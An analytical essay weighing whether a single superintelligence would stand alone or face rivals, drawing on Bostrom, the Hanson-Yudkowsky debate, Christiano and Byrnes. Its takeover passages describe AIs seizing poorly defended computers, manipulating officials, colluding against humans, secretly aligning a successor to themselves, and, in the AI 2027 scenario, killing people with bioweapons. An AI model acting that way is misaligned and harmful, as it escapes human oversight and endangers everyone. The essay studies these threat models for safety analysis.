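# Should we plan for a single superintelligence that stands alone?

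## What a lone superintelligence would be

A lone superintelligence is a single artificial intelligence so far ahead of everything else that no rival, human or machine, can restrain it. Much of the writing about advanced AI treats this as the end point of development, with one system passing human ability and pulling away from its competitors, after which its goals determine what happens to everyone. Writers call this outcome unipolar, meaning that one actor holds the power to shape the future. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold that power, as states and large companies do now.

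People often take the idea of a lone superintelligence for granted, perhaps because it is easy to grasp. The idea depends on a few terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings.

### Superintelligence and how it might arrive

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open how it might be built, so a digital computer, a set of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue could qualify. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

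Superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans, so a world could contain dozens of superintelligences at once, each far more capable than any person and none of them in charge. Networked computers also count, so "one" superintelligence need not be one machine in one place. It is not obvious where a network stops being a single intellect and becomes a collective superintelligence, a group with superhuman ability that no single member has.

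Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could take decades or days. When people expect it to be quick they often speak of an "intelligence explosion", which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. (That is a higher bar than Bostrom's, since humanity as a whole can do a lot more than its cleverest member.)

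The mechanism behind a fast takeoff is usually recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the intelligence of man "would be left far behind". Good also guessed that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

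Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people generally, want from it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *Superintelligence* (2014), is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might have almost any aim. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used an older term, "Friendly" with a capital F, to describe a system's ultimate values and final behaviour. In a 2008 exchange included in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he objected to treating dominance as unfriendliness. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. Claims about a system's power and claims about its goals therefore need separate arguments.

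### Singletons, with and without AI

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

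This definition doesn't involve AI, and neither do most of Bostrom's examples. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code might also be a singleton. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, then once enough people have adopted it and can tell who is complying, the holdouts have selfish reasons to join, and the code could end up governing everyone. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, what matters is that humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent.

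Bostrom counts a superintelligent machine as a singleton only if it is powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. The most capable AI in the world therefore need not be a singleton. Suppose a superintelligence outdoes every human at everything and is three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor. It is not a singleton if the competitor can still block it or a government can still cut its power.

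Calling something a singleton also doesn't settle much about what life under it would be like. Bostrom pointed out that a singleton could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable from day to day. At the other extreme, LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry on a forum for writing about rationality and AI, allows for one that wipes out civilisation when it comes to power.

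Bostrom also proposed the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. He argued that people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and lately international bodies, and that this trend, if it continues, ends in one unit. He added that better surveillance and lie detection could make central control easier. A catastrophe could also build support for it, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations, and an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. But he also noted that cryptography might make centralised control harder, and that people who judged the risks too great might resist.

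This is suggestive at best. A trend towards larger units could stop at three or four of them, and "eventually" could mean any date. More importantly, the hypothesis covers world republics and shared moral codes as well as machines, so someone can accept Bostrom's "more likely than not" without accepting any particular claim about a lone superintelligence.

Later writers have used "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom did. The essay *Paths to singleton*, for instance, uses it to mean a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. That is close to the subject of this report, but applying Bostrom's hypothesis to it requires a separate argument.

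### Decisive strategic advantage

Arguments that a very capable AI could become a singleton usually rely on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. A state that could ruin every other state but would be ruined in return doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage.

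History offers no clean example. In Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. That seems right, but the advantage would then depend on divisions among the victims as well as on the conqueror's technology.

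The group also argued about the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Neither view can be tested, but the case does show that a country can hold a great advantage without using it. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, Walker attributes American restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" and suggests that an AI might face few such barriers.

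In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence *might* obtain a decisive strategic advantage, and would then be *in a position* to form a singleton. Someone who expects a lone superintelligence has to argue both that it would gain this advantage and that it would use it to form a singleton.

### The best, the limit and the unrivalled

"A single, maximally capable AI" runs together three ideas that have little to do with one another.

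In one sense, a lone superintelligence is the best system at a given time. Barring ties, some system is always the best. Which one it is can change every month, and being the best does not imply control over anybody.

A system at the limit of what is possible would be a mind that no further research could improve. It isn't clear that there is any such limit. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents can in principle be arbitrarily smart, which would mean there is none, and the formal measures that identify a "most intelligent" agent have their own problems. If there is a limit, a system that reached it would stop improving, and the systems behind it would catch up unless it prevented them. A hard limit on intelligence would therefore, if anything, make it more difficult for one system to stay ahead.

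A lone superintelligence can also mean a system without rivals, which is the sense that matters for power. Whether a system has rivals depends as much on everyone else as on the system. Without rivals, a system may need surprisingly little ability to become very powerful. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the next chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a threshold of capability above which a "wise singleton" could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks, and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents. The threshold appears to be low enough that human intelligence already passes it. If so, humanity is kept from that future mostly by disunity and imprudence, and a fairly modest mind without opponents could do things that a brilliant one with many rivals could not.

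These ideas require different evidence as well as different definitions. Evidence that AI can improve itself quickly is evidence that some system will become very capable, but it supports the claim that this system will have no rivals only if other systems are not improving in the same way at nearly the same time.

### How one system became the assumption

The history usually starts with Good, whose claim was limited. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. The first machine matters in his argument because it ends the need for human inventors. No step in the argument concerns competitors, and Good expected more machines to follow, all designed by ultraintelligent ones.

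In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether the first such machine would leave the rest behind. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the main topic as the likelihood of a sudden takeoff, or "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this.

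The nearest real case Hanson knew to the UberTool plan, in which tools are used to build better tools, was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to do this with computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, having displaced almost nothing. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if the UberTool plan isn't reasonable, it is reasonable to fear that a single AI mind will take over the world. Yudkowsky answered mainly by pointing to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

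Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in self-improving tools can come to nothing. But it is a single case, and his tools assisted researchers whose own abilities stayed the same, so it is weaker evidence about what happens once the tools do the research themselves. By the end of that November, Yudkowsky was defending singletons themselves. In *Singletons Rule OK*, he argued that a benign one is possible and may be preferable to many agents who can secure themselves only by constant defence and deterrence.

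Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest statement of the idea. Brundage (2015) judged the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, and its terms "singleton" and "decisive advantage" came into common use. People who used them did not always keep Bostrom's conditional wording. In a later exchange, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson rightly complained that his opponent kept assuming a single dominant AI, which the argument was supposed to establish. He objected that such an AI exists only after it has outgrown all the others, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. The reply was that no superintelligence is needed, because developers have a poor idea of what their models can do even while training them. That may well be true, but it explains how a developer could miss a system's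 growth, not why only one system would grow.

### Planning for one outcome

A planning target is the scenario that people design a strategy for and judge it against. It need not be the most probable one. Engineers, for example, build sea walls for a storm that will almost certainly not come this year. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) worked from a scenario in this way. They identified what would be distinctive about a world facing superintelligence, and from that they derived the considerations that long-term AI policy should give extra weight.

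The outcome we plan for affects which problems look urgent. *Paths to singleton* suggests that if one AI will end up in control, its values must be perfectly compatible with the continued existence of humans, and getting them right might be the only problem worth solving. If several AIs will share power, institutions that keep them cooperating with one another and with people may matter more. Our choice of what to plan for may also affect what happens. The same essay observes that a forecast has to account for people's efforts to change the outcome, just as predicting the fate of a burning building requires allowing for the firefighters.

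Deciding whether a lone superintelligence deserves this role means answering four questions.

1. Is the outcome coherent? "The most capable mind" may not pick out anything definite, and it may be unclear when many connected systems count as one.
2. Is it likely? This depends on how far ahead a leader could get, on whether its rivals could keep up, and on whether separate AIs might combine.
3. Would it last? Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if it had the surveillance and security technology to suppress internal challenges. *Paths to singleton* goes further and treats stability as overwhelmingly likely.
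4. Should people build their plans on it? An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough and preparation would help. A likely one may deserve less if the same measures would serve just as well in a world of many AIs.

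## The case that the first system to pull ahead will stand alone

People who expect a lone superintelligence usually picture one developer's AI beginning recursive self-improvement, which speeds up its progress. In this scenario, the AI may start only a few months ahead of other systems, but it then improves so much each month that the gap in ability becomes very large. The leading system has a reason to stop the others, because a rival superintelligence is one of the few things that could get in its way, and it acts before anyone can respond.

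*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a fictional scenario that puts dates on the early steps. By the middle of 2027, AI agents at an invented company called OpenBrain have automated most of its research and sped up its progress tenfold. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

This argument holds only if every step does, so a few moderately doubtful steps can make the conclusion rather doubtful. But people who defend the conclusion don't all rely on the same steps. Some think an AI could leap ahead without improving itself, and others have argued that no leap is needed.

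### Why progress might feed on itself

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson, compares self-improvement to owning a bond. If you spend the interest, your total earnings grow linearly, y = mt. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, your holdings grow in proportion to their size, dy/dt = my, which gives compound growth, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is reinvesting in this sense.

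Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would either peter out, because improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or go "foom". Anything in between, such as steady compound growth, would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

A reader objected that m can have any value, so the equation draws no line between fast and slow. That is true of the equation Yudkowsky wrote down, but his claim makes more sense with a slightly more general one, dy/dt = my^p, where p reflects how strongly improvements speed up further improvement. If p is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant. If p is even slightly above 1, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and in the model capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. So steady exponential growth does require something of a coincidence. But even with p above 1, the explosion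 could be decades away if m is small. Progress also continues when p is below 1. With p at one half, for example, capability still grows with the square of time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky later identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. p is a crude stand-in for those returns, and its value is very uncertain.

He also described how a system could jump ahead by finding more resources. Imagine an AI on a thousand processors that will need fifty years to make the changes it has in mind. It studies the software that runs the internet and takes over the poorly defended computers, though it might also be able to rent them legally. Even if ten thousand times as much computing makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years become five, and every later improvement applies to far more hardware. By comparison, the brains of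 our ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold. AI does differ from evolution in this way, but a system that already runs on a large share of the world's best chips has less to gain from acquiring more hardware.

Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this. When a reader asked how he could then rule out a slow takeoff, he compared the problem to predicting an asteroid's path. You can know that it must pass through a small region of space to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. The argument works only if a slow takeoff requires a narrow range of conditions, and the equation above suggests that the range could be fairly wide.

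### Why the gains might stay in one place

Hanson expected, roughly, that improvements would spread and many systems would take off together. Yudkowsky answered, in another post in their debate, that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it, so whatever they later learn about apples is, in effect, in two different languages. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble exchanging improvements to their code. He granted that very sophisticated AIs might manage it, but thought such systems would already understand AI theory, so the takeoff should have started before they existed.

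His evidence was the state of the field in 2008, when nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. Developers can now do something close to that by building on published models and training new systems on the output of existing ones. Most leading systems also have broadly similar designs. A company might still keep its improvements secret, but its ability to do so depends more on its security and the loyalty of its staff than on how minds work.

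Another of Yudkowsky's reasons, that AIs would compete for computing power, has held up better. Systems can't all have full use of the same computer at once, the way they can all use the same good design. An AI that took over the poorly defended computing power on the internet could then defend it against other AIs. Whatever its final goals, the leader would have a reason to stop rivals, because doing so would help it stay ahead.

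### Why a leader might press its advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought two independent projects were unlikely to be taking off at the same time if takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks. If it lasted years or decades, several projects could be taking off at once. But even a project with a decisive lead might hold back, as the United States did with its atomic monopoly.

Bostrom attributed this restraint to how people and their organisations work. They usually dislike large gambles, and a state won't normally stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. They often follow rules and customs where a pure maximiser would calculate. They may be unsure how strong they are. A would-be world ruler also needs the help of many people, who may refuse or turn on him later. Most people would also find the deaths and expense of a war of conquest appalling.

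An AI might have none of these frictions. It could always value twice the resources twice as much, which would make large gambles attractive. It could estimate its chances better than a general staff can. It could also carry out its plans through copies of itself that share its goals, so it would not need to win over officers or worry about a coup.

I find this a persuasive explanation of why human restraint is poor evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to take over. A system with modest goals, or one that cared about people's consent, could be perfectly unified and still hold back. The argument also depends on the copies staying united, and copies with different memories and tasks might come to disagree.

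### A small group with a better idea

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues for a sharp and local takeoff that doesn't depend on self-improvement. In this scenario, a small team builds a superintelligence with little computing power and almost no warning. Byrnes admits that most of his colleagues now laugh at this view. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think instead that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

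Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, its folded outer part, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats across about a hundred million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in our fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found and that language models lack. He doesn't argue in this post that language models will fail to reach superintelligence by their own route, and in June 2025 he thought we would find out quite soon whether they do.

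His other premises are about how much computing and research this kind of AI would need. He guesses that a human-level version would need about one consumer gaming chip, even to train it from scratch. That is a thousand times less computing than went into training language models in 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and thirty more person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as putting the same gap at millions. The change might take two years, or it might happen within a single training run. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from nothing. Getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work. AI that does AI research would shorten the period further, but he thinks the important part would be over by then.

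Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors would be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, but he argues that the first to do so would gain too much too quickly for the others to catch up. A system that steals some chips can use them to try to get more or to sabotage its competitors. If he is right that the change will take two years or less, a head start of weeks could be enough. If it takes a decade, his low estimate of the computing power needed is a reason to expect many competing systems.

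The longest reply below the post disputes the speed. The commenter expects the first versions of the new method to be weak and inefficient, perhaps combined with language models, and to run on enormous clusters of chips. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The commenter adds that even simple ideas can take a long time to work out. Modern language models took many years to develop, though a thirty-page guide could explain them. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play, and notes that computers took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go.

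Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He asked what could hold a new method back from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, without also preventing it from being impressive. The commenter's answer is efficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain does, and closing that gap would take a while. This seems more plausible to me, because inefficient early versions are the norm in technology and because investors now pay for very large clusters. But the brain does show that a much more efficient method exists, and nobody can say how far researchers are from finding it. (Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years.)

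### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

In 2019 Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world, since even the best war fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, and companies quite often have leads of that size.

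In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo retracted a key step, writing "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars speed up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If the leading project makes only a tenth of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

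Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research was unevenly spread. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure. A commenter added that spies and leaks might not speed up as much as the technology does, which would make secrets easier to keep relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations. The gradual version of the argument therefore still works, but only if one project does a large share of the world's research or keeps its discoveries unusually well hidden.

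### From intelligence to control

The step from being far more intelligent to being in charge of the world has the least support. Among people, the cleverest are rarely the most powerful. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to reach a theory of everything by sitting in a cellar and thinking, when some knowledge takes experiments on the scale of a particle collider. An AI also needs chips and electricity, and for now people make the chips and run the power stations, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. Governments have armies, and if they noticed a takeover in time, they could try to cut the power.

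Defenders reply that an AI could start with unexploited opportunities to gain power, which Byrnes calls "free energy". These include chips that nobody has secured, profitable trades that nobody has made and people whom a good enough manipulator could win over. A superintelligence may find a great many such opportunities where a human con artist would find very few. Kokotajlo imagines AIs taking over a company, which then captures the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. Small groups have often gained control of large ones without superhuman intelligence.

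Byrnes gives two answers to the objection that an AI would still depend on people. The AI could manoeuvre itself into power, wait a few decades while the world builds more robots and chips, and only then dispense with humans. He actually believes it could happen faster, with AIs wiping out humanity and rebuilding an industrial base after very little preparation, because there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. The slower answer seems much stronger to me, because it only requires people to keep building things that are useful to them, while the faster one requires a small number of machines to repair power lines and restart chip factories without human help.

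These replies show that control needn't involve robot armies, though they are less convincing about control over everyone. Persuading some officials and stealing some chips would make an AI powerful, but a lone superintelligence needs to be beyond the reach of every state and every other AI. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested control of more than half of the world's economic output as an upper limit on what this would take. At that point military force would probably be enough. Nobody knows how much less economic control would suffice.

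The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities first, leaving a dangerous newcomer with little to exploit. For example, fairly capable AIs would already have patched software and bid up the price of computing. Byrnes answers that a much smarter system would find openings the earlier ones had missed. He thinks this would hold even if progress came in three or five stages, because at least one stage would be large enough for the newcomer to crush everything that came before it. He may be right, but his argument assumes a big jump in ability at some stage, and his critics dispute how big the jumps will be. If rivals stay close to the leader, it will find far fewer openings that they have missed.

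### How much the defenders claim

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario of this kind, doesn't end with one AI outrunning all the others. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and presents itself as an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation. In both endings, the leading American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its AI Agent-4 has been trying to align its successor to itself instead of to humans. *StanislavKrym's Shortform* notes that the American leader has only about twice the computing power of its Chinese rival and moves about twice as fast.

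In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and one AI ends up in control through a deal between two earlier ones. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace agreement between their countries but is really a bargain between themselves, and they settle on a joint successor called Consensus-1. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

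In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that let copies of Agent-4 coordinate, gathers evidence against Agent-4 and shuts it down. OpenBrain replaces it with more transparent systems, and the American government gives the company its domestic competitors' computing power. After further struggles and compromises, the world's countries join a highly federated world government. That government could count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though not as a lone superintelligence.

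*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, explores a closer race. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind going into 2027, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

Yudkowsky's position is now milder than his 2008 posts might suggest. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they find it plausible that a single AI will make some breakthrough, use its first-mover advantage to dominate its competitors and so control the world. They don't say that this will necessarily happen, and they describe it as "a hard call". They use "a single AI" loosely, for any amount of powerful machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows, so a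 million copies with the same aim would count as one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's warning doesn't depend on whether one superintelligence stands alone. If there are many, they expect them to respect one another's property and take ours. They compare humans to hens. If you saw a farmer collecting eggs, you wouldn't conclude that he would rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is sincere. People can't do this, so we would be left out of the most valuable agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They are fairly sure that the humans would end up in charge, though they wouldn't try to predict when the revolution would come.

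## The case that several rival AIs will persist

Someone can expect AI to transform the world very quickly and still expect many rival AIs to remain. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds might double every week to month, compared with about every 25 years for today's world economy. They disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought one project could grow almost alone, while Hanson expected growth to spread among many AI developers who buy from, copy and compete with one another.

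Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering the systems that will exist just before a transformative one. Others accept that one AI may take a clear lead but expect its rivals to combine against it.

### Many small innovations

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after a live debate, Hanson says the dispute depends on how big the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a team found one powerful enough, its AI could look for further insights better than all the other teams combined. The AI would find the next one, rebuild itself to use it, and within weeks know more than the rest of the world. Hanson accepts that a big enough insight might do this, but he thinks such insights are very rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with wide uses are rarer still and usually need many smaller ones to support them, and intelligence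 has about the widest use there is.

He wrote in 2008 that twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would together improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for a tiny project to overtake the world.

Hanson also distinguishes between firms and nations. A firm can do well with a small secret team, because one clever idea can make a big difference to one product. A nation that shut out foreign ideas would soon suffer, because its economy depends on far more ideas than its own people can produce. He thinks an AI that can do nearly every mental task is more like a nation, so he expects it to draw on the work of a great many teams, none of them far ahead of the others.

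The other half of the argument is that competitors can copy one another. New technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles, as when steam cars competed with petrol ones, and then settle on a few standards, which make it easier to use a competitor's ideas. Hanson listed other conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks, reliance on one another for supplies, and antitrust law. Developers who feared being left behind could also swap shares in one another's projects. The gap between competitors would widen if a few design choices were crucial, or if the first to arrive could easily seize and defend resources. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it, but expected the factors that widen a lead to outweigh the others.

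Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily between people than between early organisms. He explained our dominance over chimpanzees similarly, arguing that language let humans accumulate culture, and that chimpanzees could neither copy this nor make themselves useful enough to share in the benefits.

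Hanson's argument therefore depends on what rivals can see. Competitors can learn a good deal from an AI a company sells, but much less from one it keeps for its own research, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool did with its tools. A commenter on *Debating Yudkowsky* raised a related problem. Even if every insight is small, the first AI researcher to surpass the best human might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights per week. That would be a large advantage, but only until a rival had a comparable researcher.

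### The record since 2008

Large language models provide some evidence for each man's view. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers have since got remarkably far by training fairly simple architectures on enormous amounts of text, which seems to count against his view. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and these models do. Much of their improvement has come from cheaper computing and accumulated engineering, as he expected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as an advance on GPT-3 in many small ways.

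Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that discarded everything humans had learned about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one unusually large advance, like one unusually large earthquake, shouldn't much change our estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. A Go program is also closer to a product than to a nation, because it plays only one game.

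Hanson suggested using citations to test whether progress in machine learning comes in unusually large lumps. In most scientific fields, the distribution of citations looks about the same once you divide each paper's count by the field's average. If machine learning advances less evenly than other fields, he would expect a few papers to receive an unusually large share of its citations. The test is sensible, but it would prove less than Hanson wanted, because researchers may cite the best paper in their field about equally often whether it was a huge advance or a modest one. Hanson considered this possibility and thought it unlikely.

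Overall, Hanson's view of how AI improves fits the record better than Yudkowsky's does, and several companies now have similar models. The record is much weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do most of the research, because none of it comes from that situation.

### A slightly worse version first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make than the invention itself, so if many people are trying, someone will make the worse version first. Before there is an incredibly powerful AI, there should therefore be one that is merely very powerful, and it will already have changed the economy and the balance of military power. The incredibly powerful AI would then enter a world full of capable machines, whose owners have had time to prepare.

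Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the prediction in a form that people can check. Christiano expects a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Growth would have to reach about 19% a year, several times today's rate, before it reached 100%. (Christiano still gave roughly a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff.)

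He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it, so mediocre ones will already have sped up everybody's research by the time the great one arrives.

Yudkowsky doubts that the earlier versions will matter. In a 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, he said that a slightly worse AI might exist and still be irrelevant. His examples include the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker predecessor that destroyed slightly smaller cities. He also says that the number of neurons grew about fourfold from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships.

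Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution wasn't trying to produce scientists. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when somebody finally notices. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer easy gains of this kind undiscovered. This is a good answer, though it doesn't rule out a discovery that is hard to make and very valuable.

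Even if Christiano is right about all this, he hasn't quite shown that there will be several rivals. He compares each system with the one before it, and the same company could build both. A company could take every small step before its competitors and keep the results to itself.

Gradual progress can also leave a large gap between the leading AI and its rivals. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When the leader reaches 200, a rival six months behind is at about 115, and a rival one month behind is at about 183. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, but only the second rival seems able to do much to check the leader. So Christiano's argument makes it likely that the leading AI will meet strong opposition from older systems, but it supports expecting a contest among equals only if the followers stay close.

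### Coalitions against a leader

An early lead often grows, since a company with more chips can earn more money and buy more chips. Human organisations eventually suffer from their size, because departments pursue their own interests and information gets lost between them. An AI that consists of many copies with the same goals might avoid most of these problems. Its copies could also exchange terabytes of data a second, compared with a few words for people. It might therefore keep benefiting from size long after a human company or empire would have stalled.

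That alone doesn't make the leader's share of power grow. If all the AIs double in size every three months, one that starts twice as large as its rival stays twice as large. The leader's share increases only if it grows by a higher percentage than its rivals, perhaps because a larger system uses each chip better.

Strategy games in which players build empires suggest how rival AIs might respond to a leader. Against the computer, a good player who gets ahead tends to keep extending the lead until the win is all but certain. This happens much less often against other people, who can see where the growth will end and ally against the strongest or most aggressive player. These alliances often settle into two blocs of about equal strength. AIs could reason in the same way. A leader that would beat any single rival might lose to several at once, so the rivals have good reason to combine before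 it outgrows them all.

Suppose four AIs, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the world's power. Assume for now that power simply adds up and the larger total wins.

| Sides | Totals |
|---|---|
| A against B | 40 to 25 |
| A against C and D | 40 to 35 |
| A against B and D | 40 to 40 |
| A against B and C | 40 to 45 |
| A against B, C and D | 40 to 60 |
| A and D against B and C | 55 to 45 |

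A can defeat any single rival, but it loses by a wide margin if all three unite against it. It needs only one ally to win. D is the weakest of the four, but it can decide the outcome by changing sides.

D should be wary of A's offers. If A and D defeat B and C and divide the winnings in proportion to their strength, A ends up with about 73 points and D with about 27. A can then take the rest whenever it likes. D would be safe only if it received at least 35 of the 45 captured points, enough to draw level with A at 50. A might still agree, since it would gain 10 points, but D would have to trust A to hand over most of the winnings after the war.

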